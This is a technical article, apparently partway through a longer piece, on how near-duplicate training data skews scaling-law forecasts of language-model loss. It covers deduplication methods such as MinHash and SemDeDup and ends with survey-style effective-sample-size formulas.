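# How redundant training data distorts scaling-law forecasts of model capability

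## Scaling laws and what they assume about data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a language model will perform from its number of parameters (adjustable weights), N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D. A token is a unit of data, which in text is a word or a piece of a word. Biologists train similar models on protein sequences, where a token is one amino acid. Developers use scaling laws to choose the size of a training run before they pay for it. Forecasters use them to estimate how good future models will be and when the supply of training data will run short.

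Both uses depend on D being a sensible measure of how much there is to learn from, which it often isn't. Much web text and most protein sequence data consist of copies or near-copies, and a raw token count includes them as if they were new.

### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss. For each position in a text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over text kept out of training to get the held-out loss. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. A loss of 1.97 is a perplexity of about 7.2, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for comparing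 developers' models and informing shared safety standards.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised spending extra compute mostly on larger models, so that ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times the tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The disagreement came partly from the 2020 study's use of one fixed learning-rate schedule (the plan by which parameter updates shrink during training) for every run,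 which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice with a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same compute that had gone into Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark they tried. The formula they fitted now goes by its name:

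L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, because language is partly unpredictable even to an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the additional loss from a model being too small to represent all the patterns in the data, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the additional loss from training on too little data. Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so when compute is fixed, reducing one of the last two terms increases the other, and the law can be used to find the N and D that minimize the predicted loss.

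The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original team had averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the optimizer stop too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed. Rounding added to the error, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fit implied that the best use of compute was about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit implied about 20, which is what Chinchilla had. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

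With them, the data term works out as follows.

| Training tokens (D) | Data term (B/D^β) |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.458 |
| 100 billion | 0.197 |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 |
| 10 trillion | 0.037 |

Every tenfold increase in D multiplies the data term by about 0.43, so the absolute gains shrink quickly. Going from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.26, while going from 1 to 10 trillion lowers it by less than 0.05. Halving the term requires about 6.7 times as much data. The underlying runs stopped at 500 billion tokens, so the last two rows are extrapolations. For Chinchilla itself, the formula gives 1.817 for the floor, 0.082 for the model term and 0.075 for the data term, a total of 1.97. Scaling can remove only about 0.16 of that, so errors in the second decimal place matter.

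### From small runs to a forecast

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. Researchers therefore train a series of small models, called a scaling ladder, fit the law to their losses, and put the N and D of the planned run into the formula. The small models normally share the large model's architecture and mixture of data sources. For example, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the Marin Project's open ladder, Delphi, has 81 small runs for fitting and 7 larger ones for checking the predictions, the largest of which uses nearly 300 times the compute of the biggest small run. Such large extrapolations can work, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) warns that laws fitted to models of a few million parameters, though possible with rigorous tuning, must be extrapolated with care.

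A forecast for a future year also needs a trend in dataset size. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 1 on about 1 trillion tokens and its Llama 4 models on up to 40 trillion. If the constants above applied to those models, and all 40 trillion tokens were as useful as new ones, the data term would have fallen from 0.085 to 0.022.

Forecasts of when data will run out use the same law to estimate how many tokens a model needs, then compare that with an estimate of how much text exists. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how many tokens a model of a given size needs to make the best use of its compute: about 1.5 trillion for 67 billion parameters, 21 trillion for a trillion parameters, and 216 trillion for ten trillion. Redundancy affects the estimates of both need and supply, since the stock of text contains copies too.

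Trends in loss over time are less reliable than the scaling law itself. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that the logarithm of perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated this decline.

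A model's capability also depends on more than its loss. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, regards loss as a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict tokens. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, uses OpenAI's figures to compare GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Even before reinforcement learning, benchmark accuracy does not follow loss in any simple way. An error in the loss forecast therefore affects the capability forecast only indirectly.

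### Every token a fresh draw

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the data term by considering a model trained on D data points "that we can only see once". At each training step, the optimizer uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move. Each example gives a noisy estimate of that direction. When the examples are independent, the noise averages out at a known rate, and theory suggests an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of D. The fitted exponents are lower than a half, but this reasoning explains why the term is a power of D.

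That reasoning fails when the data contains copies. If ten examples in a batch are identical, averaging them removes no noise, and they provide only as much information as one. A copy that appears much later in training may still help, because the parameters have changed by then. D in the formula stands for the number of independent draws, and the raw token count is a proxy for it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states the assumption that every training token is unique.

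Hoffmann and colleagues describe the original experiments as lying in the "infinite data regime", but this does not establish that they met this condition. The phrase means only that each run used fewer tokens than the corpus contained, so no run started a second pass. A run can satisfy this and still read the same paragraph fifty times, if the paragraph occurs fifty times in the corpus. Developers choose the number of passes, or epochs, but they have to examine the corpus to learn how many copies it contains.

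### Exact, near- and semantic duplicates

Which items count as copies depends on how strictly one defines the term. An exact duplicate is an identical item, such as a press release that many websites post word for word. A near-duplicate has small edits, as when two newspapers run the same agency story under different headlines and one cuts the last sentence. A semantic duplicate has the same content in a different form, such as the German translation of an encyclopedia article. The two versions may share hardly any tokens, so a program that compares strings of characters will miss the match.

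Cytochrome c, a protein of a little over 100 amino acids that cells use in releasing energy from food, can illustrate all three kinds of duplicate. The human and chimpanzee versions are exact duplicates. The rhesus macaque's version differs from them at one position, which makes it a near-duplicate with a sequence identity (the percentage of aligned positions at which two proteins have the same amino acid) of about 99%. Baker's yeast has a version that folds into the same shape and does the same job, although only around 60% of its positions match the human one. This is the closest proteins come to a semantic duplicate. The analogy is loose, because the positions where yeast differs show which changes the protein tolerates, and a model may well learn from that.

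The number of unique tokens, U, means little without a stated similarity threshold. If those four cytochromes were a dataset, merging only identical sequences would leave three, merging at 90% identity would leave two, and merging at 50% would leave one. The public protein database UniProt comes in versions clustered at these three thresholds, called UniRef100, UniRef90 and UniRef50. Text has no comparably standard set of thresholds, so two teams that both report "deduplicated" tokens may have counted different things.

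### Where redundancy enters a forecast

Redundancy can distort a forecast by overstating the amount of training data, changing the shape of the loss curve, or putting training data into the test set.

Most obviously, redundant data inflates the size axis, which biases the extrapolation when the share of copies differs between the ladder and the large run. A constant share does no harm. If half of every dataset consists of worthless copies, the true data term is B/(D/2)^β, which equals 2^β × B/D^β. The fit absorbs the factor 2^β into the constant B, and the forecast for a larger run on the same kind of data is still correct. But the share is likely to differ, because a small random sample rarely includes both copies of a document. Suppose that every document in a corpus of 1 trillion tokens occurs exactly twice. In a small run on a random 1% of the corpus, only about 1% of the sampled documents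 will have their copy in the sample too, so the ladder contains almost no repeats. The full run contains only 500 billion unique tokens. If second copies add nothing, the data term for the full run is 0.110, where the ladder predicted 0.085. The forecast loss is too low by about 0.025, more than a fifth of the true data term. Matching the mixture of sources between the ladder and the large run, as good practice recommends, does not prevent this error.

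In that example, replacing 1 trillion with 500 billion would correct the forecast. Changing one number may not always be enough. Copies could gradually flatten the loss curve, or bend it upward if the model begins to memorize the repeated text at the expense of everything else, and either effect could depend on model size as well as on the data. The loss would then no longer follow B/D^β for any choice of D, which is why several groups have proposed laws with extra terms for repeated data.

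The remaining distortion comes from how loss is measured. If the held-out text includes passages that also occur in the training set, part of the measured loss reflects recall. This overlap tends to grow with D, since a larger training set is more likely to contain a copy of any given test passage, so the loss appears to fall faster than it does on new text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that leakage between training and test sets might make Chinchilla's results on language-modelling benchmarks look better than they were, because it had trained on four times as much data as Gopher. Duplicates could also have affected their fit of the scaling law. They used the smoothed training loss to estimate the test loss, which is sound as long as each batch is new to the model, but any copies in the corpus would have put text the model had already seen into later batches.

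Duplicates within the training set give a large run a higher loss than smaller runs on deduplicated data would predict, while duplicates shared with the test set lower its measured loss. These errors can offset each other, so a forecast can match the measured loss almost exactly and still be wrong about text that is new to the model.

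## Finding near-duplicates in text and what removing them does

A developer who wants to count unique tokens instead of raw tokens first has to find the copies. Programs do this by hashing whole documents, sorting every string in the corpus, comparing sets of short phrases, or comparing numerical summaries of what documents are about. These methods catch different kinds of copies, so they can give quite different duplicate shares for the same corpus.

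### Exact copies and repeated strings

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, always the same number for the same text. To find exact duplicates, a program hashes each document and discards it if the number has come up before. This takes one pass through the corpus and little memory. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model whose data included 99 snapshots of the web from the nonprofit archive Common Crawl. Removing exact duplicates from that data cut about 17% of the documents and left 40.21 billion.

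Hashing misses duplicates that differ by even one character. One Billion Word, a benchmark of news sentences, contains a sentence about leaving for California in 1979 twice, once with a comma after the year and once without, and the two versions have unrelated hashes. Hashing whole documents also misses passages that recur in otherwise different documents, such as a licence notice at the foot of thousands of pages.

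A suffix array finds repeated passages. To build one, a program joins the whole corpus into one string and sorts all its suffixes alphabetically, where a suffix is the text from a given position to the end. For the word "banana" the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The string "ana" occurs twice in "banana", and the two suffixes that start with it are next to each other in the list. Sorting also groups the suffixes that start with the same long passage in a corpus, so comparing each entry with the next one finds every repeated string.

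Most later work builds on *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which counted a repeated string as a duplicate only if it was at least 50 tokens long, because shorter matches are common in any text. The team inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no false positives, and doubled that length to be safe. For C4, a 350 GB corpus of 360 million cleaned web documents, building the suffix array used to find the repeats took just under 12 hours on a 96-core machine and filled 1.5 TB. The K2-V2 corpus has over a hundred times as many documents. Most developers check only whole documents, according to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), and this leaves web templates, navigation bars, quotations and copied code in place.

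### Near-duplicates and MinHash

C4's 360 million documents form about 65 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash, an algorithm from 1997, estimates how much two documents overlap by comparing a short signature of each.

Suppose one notice reads "the ferry leaves the harbour at nine on Monday" and another is identical except that it has "ten" instead of "nine". The program splits each notice into overlapping two-word phrases, or shingles, such as "the ferry", "ferry leaves" and "leaves the". Each notice has eight shingles. The two notices share six and have ten distinct shingles between them. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of distinct ones, which is 6/10, or 0.6.

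The program then applies a hash function to all the shingles in a notice and keeps only the smallest result. Each of the ten shingles is effectively equally likely to have the smallest hash. The program keeps the same number for both notices if that shingle is one of the six they share, but different numbers if it is one that only one notice contains, such as "at nine". The chance of a match is therefore 6 in 10, which equals the Jaccard similarity. With 100 different hash functions, each notice gets a signature of 100 numbers, and about 60 of them will match. The signature has the same length for any document, even a whole book.

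To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, the program splits each one into r groups of b numbers. It treats two documents as a possible match only if all the numbers in at least one group agree. For documents with Jaccard similarity s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s^b)^r

This is close to zero for dissimilar documents and rises steeply towards one as similarity increases. b and r determine where the rise happens, and developers choose very different values for them. Lee and colleagues used 450 groups of 20. The multilingual web corpus in *FineWeb2* (2025) uses 14 groups of 8, as did FineWeb, its English predecessor. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for the manufacturing industry, uses 20 groups of 20. Putting these values into the formula gives the chance that each setting flags a pair of documents.

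| Jaccard similarity | Lee and colleagues | *FineWeb2* | *ManufactuBERT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% | 2% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 92% | 21% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 93% |

If two documents have a similarity of 0.8, the first two settings would almost certainly remove one of them, and the third would probably keep both.

Shingle length also affects the similarity score. With the five-word shingles that Lee and colleagues used, the two ferry notices share only two of eight distinct shingles, so their similarity drops from 0.6 to 0.25 although they differ in one word out of nine. In a document of several hundred words, one changed word makes much less difference. Lee and colleagues also checked each possible match directly and accepted only pairs that had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 and were at least 80% alike, based on the number of edits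 needed to turn one text into the other. They then linked the matching pairs into clusters and kept one document from each.

### Semantic duplicates and embeddings

Semantic duplicates can be found by running each document through a neural network and using the network's internal values as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Documents with similar content have embeddings near each other. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) used a language model of 125 million parameters and took its last-layer values for the final token of each document. They sorted the embeddings of C4 documents into 11,000 clusters and compared documents only within a cluster. They counted two documents as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, was at least 1 − ε for a chosen ε.

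The result depends heavily on ε. Abbas and colleagues also applied the method to LAION-440M, which contains 440 million captioned images. Setting ε to 0.00095 removed 20% of the data, 0.07 removed 37% and 0.26 removed 80%. The dataset shrank almost linearly as ε grew, so no natural gap separates duplicates from the rest. The team adjusted ε by hand until the dataset was the size they wanted. The share of semantic duplicates therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice, and forecasts should not treat it as a measurement.

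A strict similarity threshold mainly catches pages made from a template with a place name or a person's name swapped. A looser one starts to remove pages that share a subject but little wording, such as advertisements for Nike shoes. *CuraWeb* (2026) warns that a fixed cut-off, typically a cosine similarity of 0.95, can remove too much. It proposes a weighted vote for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00, which keeps many technical documents from being removed. Even after such checks, a corpus contains documents with much the same content. Kazdan and colleagues argue that these act more like exact copies the more capable the model is.

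### How much text is duplicated

Lee and colleagues used MinHash and a suffix array to find duplicates in four English corpora. Two of these, C4 and RealNews (31 million news articles), had already been partly deduplicated by their creators.

| Corpus | Documents with a near-duplicate in the corpus (MinHash) | Tokens in repeated strings of 50 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
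| One Billion Word | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The suffix array usually finds more because it catches repeated passages in otherwise different documents. One Billion Word is the exception only because 90% of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens and so cannot match.

The study's best-known finding is a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurs 61,036 times in C4, but those copies make up only about 0.003% of the corpus's tokens. The largest cluster of near-duplicates had 250,933 documents, though most clusters, 1.8 million of them, were pairs. Many near-duplicates were machine-generated pages that differed in a name or a date. In the news corpora, they were often the same article on several sites.

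These percentages apply only to corpora of those sizes, because larger samples contain a larger share of copies. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast that share grows in DCLM-baseline, an open dataset of heavily filtered web text. Near-duplicates made up 33% of the documents in a version built from a small part of Common Crawl, and 83% in a version built from 20 times as many files. If the number of documents grew in proportion to the number of files, the larger version had only about five times as many distinct documents. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent, and if copies contribute nothing, the data term would then fall to 55% of its earlier value, rather than the 33% predicted from the raw document count.

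A dataset described as deduplicated can still contain copies. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot separately, so a page that appears in several snapshots can still occur several times. The ManufactuBERT team ran both MinHash and SemDeDup on FineWeb's manufacturing-related documents, which removed about 80% of them. Some of the removed documents were probably distinct pages on a narrow subject, since SemDeDup also removes text that is merely similar.

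### Training on deduplicated text

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4, on C4 without the near-duplicates found by MinHash, and on C4 without repeated 50-token strings. Each model made about two passes over its data. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and looked for strings of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data. After one pass, such strings made up 1.9% of the output from the model trained on the original C4, 0.19% from the one trained without near-duplicates, and 0.14% from the one trained without repeated strings. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a training document that had duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the rest over 40% of the time.

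Removing near-duplicates with MinHash made C4 only about 4% smaller, so two passes took 146,000 steps instead of 152,000, and 126 hours instead of 131. Perplexity on Wikipedia and on news sentences was no worse, and removing repeated strings lowered it by almost 3 points on Wikipedia. A forecaster who counted unique documents would have predicted about the same saving in steps.

Abbas and colleagues removed more data, training models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters on subsets of C4. One pass over the 80% of documents that SemDeDup kept gave the smaller model the same perplexity as one pass over the 96% that MinHash kept. With heavier pruning, one pass was no longer enough to match that perplexity, so the removed documents must have carried some information. But when the models trained for extra passes over the pruned data, they reached the perplexity of the full-data run with up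 to 10–15% less compute. In the image data, which had been cleaned less, 37% of the examples could be removed without any loss of accuracy. Keeping the most typical, the least typical or a random member of each group of duplicates made almost no difference there. At least for images, the gain therefore came from removing duplicates, not from choosing better examples.

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues started from web text already deduplicated with MinHash. Their method applies SemDeDup, keeps three quarters of the documents, sorts these into new clusters, and discards the documents closest to each cluster's centre, which are the most typical. The main experiment kept a quarter of the documents overall, from a source four times as large as the training set, so that the models trained on selected and random data used the same number of tokens. With 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion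 tokens, the D4 model reached the baseline's perplexity in about 20% fewer updates and scored about 2% higher on average across 16 language tasks. Selecting the data took 888 GPU-hours and saved about 4,300.

Another experiment tested the effect of scarce data. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, either all new random text or 20 billion tokens seen twice. Compared with all-new random text, repeating random text raised the loss on held-out text from sources other than web crawls by about 0.007, while repeating text chosen by D4 lowered it by about 0.010. Both differences are small, but each is several times the variation between repeated runs.

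However, besides removing copies, D4 moves the training data away from the typical web page, so it is not surprising that its models always did worse than the baseline on held-out web pages. They did better on other held-out text. The loss on web pages rose most for those with near-copies in the training data, so removing those copies also explains part of the increase. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), researchers had tested SemDeDup and D4 only on noisy Common Crawl text, and nobody had shown that they help on cleaner data.

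### Effects on the terms of the scaling law

These experiments each compare only a few model and dataset sizes, so they don't show how deduplication changes a scaling law. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on QualityPajama, a collection of 23 datasets made from the same web text, and fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to each dataset. Fourteen datasets came from filtering, for instance by removing offensive pages, garbled text or duplicates. The other nine contained text that a language model had rewritten, in some cases mixed with the original text.

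The fitted constants for several of the filters are below. They are on a different scale from the Chinchilla constants, so only the changes between rows matter. The first three rows add filters cumulatively, and the last three each deduplicate the third row's data in a different way.

| Training data | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal of offensive pages | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
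| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Garbled text also removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Near-duplicates removed, similarity 0.9 | 2,445 | 0.36 | 270 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Near-duplicates removed, similarity 0.7 | 3,247 | 0.38 | 187 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the data and cut B by almost two thirds. The other constants moved too. If copies were only worthless tokens that inflate D, B would have fallen by about 3% and the other constants would not have changed. At 100 billion tokens, the removal roughly halved the data term. Ardalani and colleagues conclude that removing exact duplicates reduces the compute needed by a factor of 100, and removing near-duplicates at 0.7 reduces it by a factor of 300.

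I would be wary of those factors.

These estimates come from curves extrapolated to 10^35 operations, while the largest run on filtered data used about 2 × 10^21. They are also inconsistent with each other, since the team puts the 0.7 setting at 10 times better than exact deduplication, which would make it 1,000 times better than no deduplication.

The weakest part of the fits is the floor, E. An appendix to the study covers 299 combinations of training and test data, and in 59% of them the standard formula gave an E close to zero, which is impossible for real language. In the table, exact deduplication lowered E from 0.50 to 0.05, and a lower floor alone can make a dataset look far better at very large scale. The fits for the rewritten datasets used runs of up to 200 billion tokens, compared with 40 billion for the filtered datasets, and those longer runs gave an E of about 1.4 for ordinary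 web text. This suggests that 40 billion tokens were too few to locate the floor.

Ardalani and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that pulls E towards an estimate based on the entropy of the test text. Near-zero values of E then occurred in only 3% of cases, and the differences between datasets remained. So the constants probably depend on how the data was cleaned, but the direction of the change is less certain. In the table, β falls slightly after exact deduplication, from 0.171 to 0.156, but in another set of fits in the same study it rises from 0.195 to 0.209. B and β also rise and fall together across the filters, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The team treats this as a real trade-off, but it could partly come from the fitting, because a larger B and a larger β nearly cancel over a limited range of D.

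Rewriting changed different terms. Using a language model to turn every page into questions and answers raised α from 0.38 to 0.47 and more than quadrupled A, while β fell from 0.32 to 0.29 and E hardly changed. Mixtures of rewritten and original text did better than either alone. Across all the treatments, the dataset with the lowest loss in small runs often did not have the lowest projected loss in large runs. A scaling ladder trained on one version of the data therefore poorly predicts the results of a large run on another, even when both versions come from the same web pages.

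### Much-copied pages may be better pages

Removing 17% of the data could have such a large effect if it also changed what kind of text was left. Ardalani and colleagues kept the document with the lowest perplexity in each cluster of near-duplicates, which selects for fluent text as well as removing copies. Deduplication also gives a page with 50 copies the same weight as a page with one, instead of 50 times as much. If people tend to copy good pages, this lowers the average quality of the data.

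FineWeb's developers compared removing duplicates across all Common Crawl snapshots with removing them only within each snapshot. According to Fang and colleagues, removing them across all snapshots did not always produce better models, and the released dataset keeps copies that recur between snapshots. For FineWeb2, the developers trained models on 350 billion tokens in each of several languages, before and after deduplication. Deduplication improved the models in most languages, but by very different amounts. Even in languages where it helped little, models improved when the developers put some copies back, with more repeats for documents that originally had more duplicates.

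Fang and colleagues came close to separating the two effects. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, selected in four different ways from the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-baseline. They then tested the models on 22 tasks and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| How the training documents were chosen | Copies in the sample | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
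|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of copies kept or dropped whole | many | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Documents drawn at random | few | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Whole dataset deduplicated, then drawn at random | none | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Only documents with at least seven copies, one copy of each | none | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The samples in the top two rows are meant to have roughly the same mix, because a much-copied document is more likely to be selected in both. They differ mainly in how many copies the model sees, and the sample full of copies scored 10 points lower. Random drawing and drawing after deduplication both give a sample with few or no copies, but only random drawing favours much-copied pages, and it scored 2.7 points higher. On this dataset, then, removing copies helped more by cutting redundancy than it hurt by changing the mix. The gap on MMLU looks larger, but the weaker models scored barely above guessing.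 With 12 billion parameters, the model trained on the random sample beat one trained on a deduplicated sample by 1.7 points on the tasks and 1.5 on MMLU.

Duplication is probably a sign of quality only after junk has been filtered out. Templates and spam are among the most copied items in raw web text, as the wedding sentence shows. Near-duplicates were more common in DCLM-baseline, the tenth of the RefinedWeb dataset that a quality classifier scored highest, than in RefinedWeb itself.

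Several teams therefore decide how often a document should appear instead of removing every copy. K2-V2's developers deduplicated everything and then repeated selected text to control the mix themselves. *SoftDedup* (2024) proposes weighting documents by how redundant they are, arguing that deletion loses valuable data and treats two copies the same as two thousand. Fang and colleagues ranked each document by the classifier's score and by its number of copies, sorted documents by the worse of the two ranks, and used the best ones once each. This scored 46.1 on the tasks and 46.0 on MMLU, better than any method in the table. When they had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, many of them copies, the best approach was to repeat documents up to five times according to quality. It scored 41.2, against 40.4 for avoiding repeats as far as possible.

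Whole datasets follow the same pattern. Ten passes over DCLM-baseline gave better results than one pass over ten times as much text from RefinedWeb, provided that the team increased weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorization. Repetition still lowered the score of a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline, from 0.550 with no repeated text to 0.523 when it saw a tenth as much text ten times, even with the best weight decay. Repetition hurt results on higher-quality datasets at least as much as on C4, but those datasets still gave better results because their scores started higher.

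## Effective sample size: how many independent examples a redundant dataset is worth

A model learns less from reading one text ten times than from reading ten different texts, but usually more than from reading it once. A forecaster therefore needs a number between the total count of documents and the count of unique ones. Household survey statisticians worked out such a number, the effective sample size, decades ago. It is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the redundant dataset.

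### Villages and households

Survey interviewers rarely visit households chosen at random from across a country, because the travel would cost too much. Instead, they choose some villages and interview, say, 20 households in each. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so a researcher learns less about the country from 20 households in one village than from one household in each of 20 villages.

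Suppose the survey estimates average income from n households. If the households are independent and their incomes have variance σ², the average has a variance of σ²/n. Now let m be the number of households interviewed per village, and ρ the correlation between the incomes of two households in the same village. Each household has a covariance of ρσ² with each of its m − 1 neighbours in the sample, which raises the variance of the average to

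(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish named this kind of increase the design effect in 1965. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The same arithmetic works for documents. A dataset of 1,000,000 documents in clusters of 20 near-duplicates, with ρ = 0.5, has a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so it is worth about 95,000 independent documents. The raw count overstates this about tenfold, while counting one document per cluster gives 50,000, which is too low by almost half. Even a weak correlation of ρ = 0.05 would reduce the million documents to the equivalent of about 513,000 independent ones.

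Adding more copies to the same clusters raises n_eff very little. With 50,000 clusters and ρ = 0.5, n_eff cannot exceed 50,000/0.5 = 100,000, however large the clusters become, and it reaches 95% of that limit with 20 documents per cluster.

The value of ρ depends on what the survey measures. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, put it near zero for age and sex and at 0.03 to 0.05 for some other variables. It is high for access to a village clinic, because either everyone in a village has access or nobody does. One survey therefore has a different effective sample size for each quantity it estimates. Similarly, if ten newspapers each write their own report of a football match, the reports count as little more than one example for a model learning the score, but nearly ten for one learning grammar.

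Real clusters also differ in size, so Kalton and colleagues replace m with a weighted average, the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. This is the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen household. Five villages with 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 interviews have a plain average of 20 and a weighted average of 26. With ρ = 0.05, using the weighted average raises the design effect from 1.95 to 2.25.

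The plain average is often good enough. Lynn and Gabler (2004), in *Approximations to b\*, in the Prediction of Design Effects Due to Clustering*, compared it with the exact value for 15 national samples in the European Social Survey. In 14 samples, the two differed by less than 1.2 interviews. In Norway, where the planned cluster sizes varied a lot, the plain average was 19 and the exact value was 30. In 1987 Kish proposed, on intuition, a single formula that combines the effects of clustering and unequal weights. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derived it from a statistical model and concluded that it is conservative.

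### The same calculation for training gradients

Kazdan and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models. They split a document's gradient into a part common to all documents, a part common to all documents with the same content, and a part due to the particular wording. After subtracting the first part, they define gradient alignment, ρ, as the share of the remaining variance that comes from content. The gradients of two documents with the same content then have a correlation of about ρ, and those of unrelated documents about zero. They found that ρ rises with model size, so the same dataset can be worth fewer examples to a larger model.

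Now suppose that a training run draws n documents at random from a pool of items, where an item is a piece of content and item i makes up a share w_i of the pool. Two random draws contain the same item with probability Σw². The effective pool size is the inverse of that probability:

K_eff = 1 / Σw²

If the pool has K equally common items, K_eff equals K. On average, each document in the run shares its content with (n − 1)/K_eff others. In the survey formula the corresponding number was m − 1, and substituting one for the other gives

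n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff)

For large n, this is almost the same as 1/n_eff = 1/n + ρ/K_eff. Adding documents shrinks 1/n towards zero but doesn't change ρ/K_eff, so n_eff can't exceed K_eff/ρ. The table applies the formula to a pool with K_eff = 100 million.

| Gradient alignment (ρ) | n_eff for 1 billion documents | n_eff for 10 billion documents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 million | 909 million | 1 billion |
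| 0.5 | 167 million | 196 million | 200 million |
| 1 | 91 million | 99 million | 100 million |

Ten times as much data raises the effective sample size by 82% when ρ is 0.1, but by only 9% when ρ is 1. Kazdan and colleagues also approximate the effective sample size as the smaller of n and K_eff/ρ. This approximation is least accurate when the two are equal, as they are for a billion documents at ρ = 0.1, where it gives a billion, twice the correct value.

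At ρ = 1 the effective sample size can be smaller than the number of distinct items in the run. A run that draws 100 million documents from this pool will include about 63 million distinct items, some of them several times, but n_eff is only 50 million. The uneven repetition makes the average noisier than if each item counted once. Deleting the extra copies would therefore shrink the dataset by 37% and raise its effective size by about a quarter.

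This loss would be hard to notice at any single training step. A batch of 1,000 documents from a pool of 100 million hardly ever contains two copies of the same item, so its gradient is as noisy as one from fresh data. The effect builds up over the whole run as the average gradient approaches the average for the pool, which differs from the average for the language as a whole because the pool is only a sample.

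### Counting items that are not equally common

K_eff belongs to a family of diversity counts that ecologists developed to compare habitats. They call them Hill numbers, after Mark Hill, who brought them under one formula in 1973:

D_q = (Σ w^q)^(1/(1 − q))

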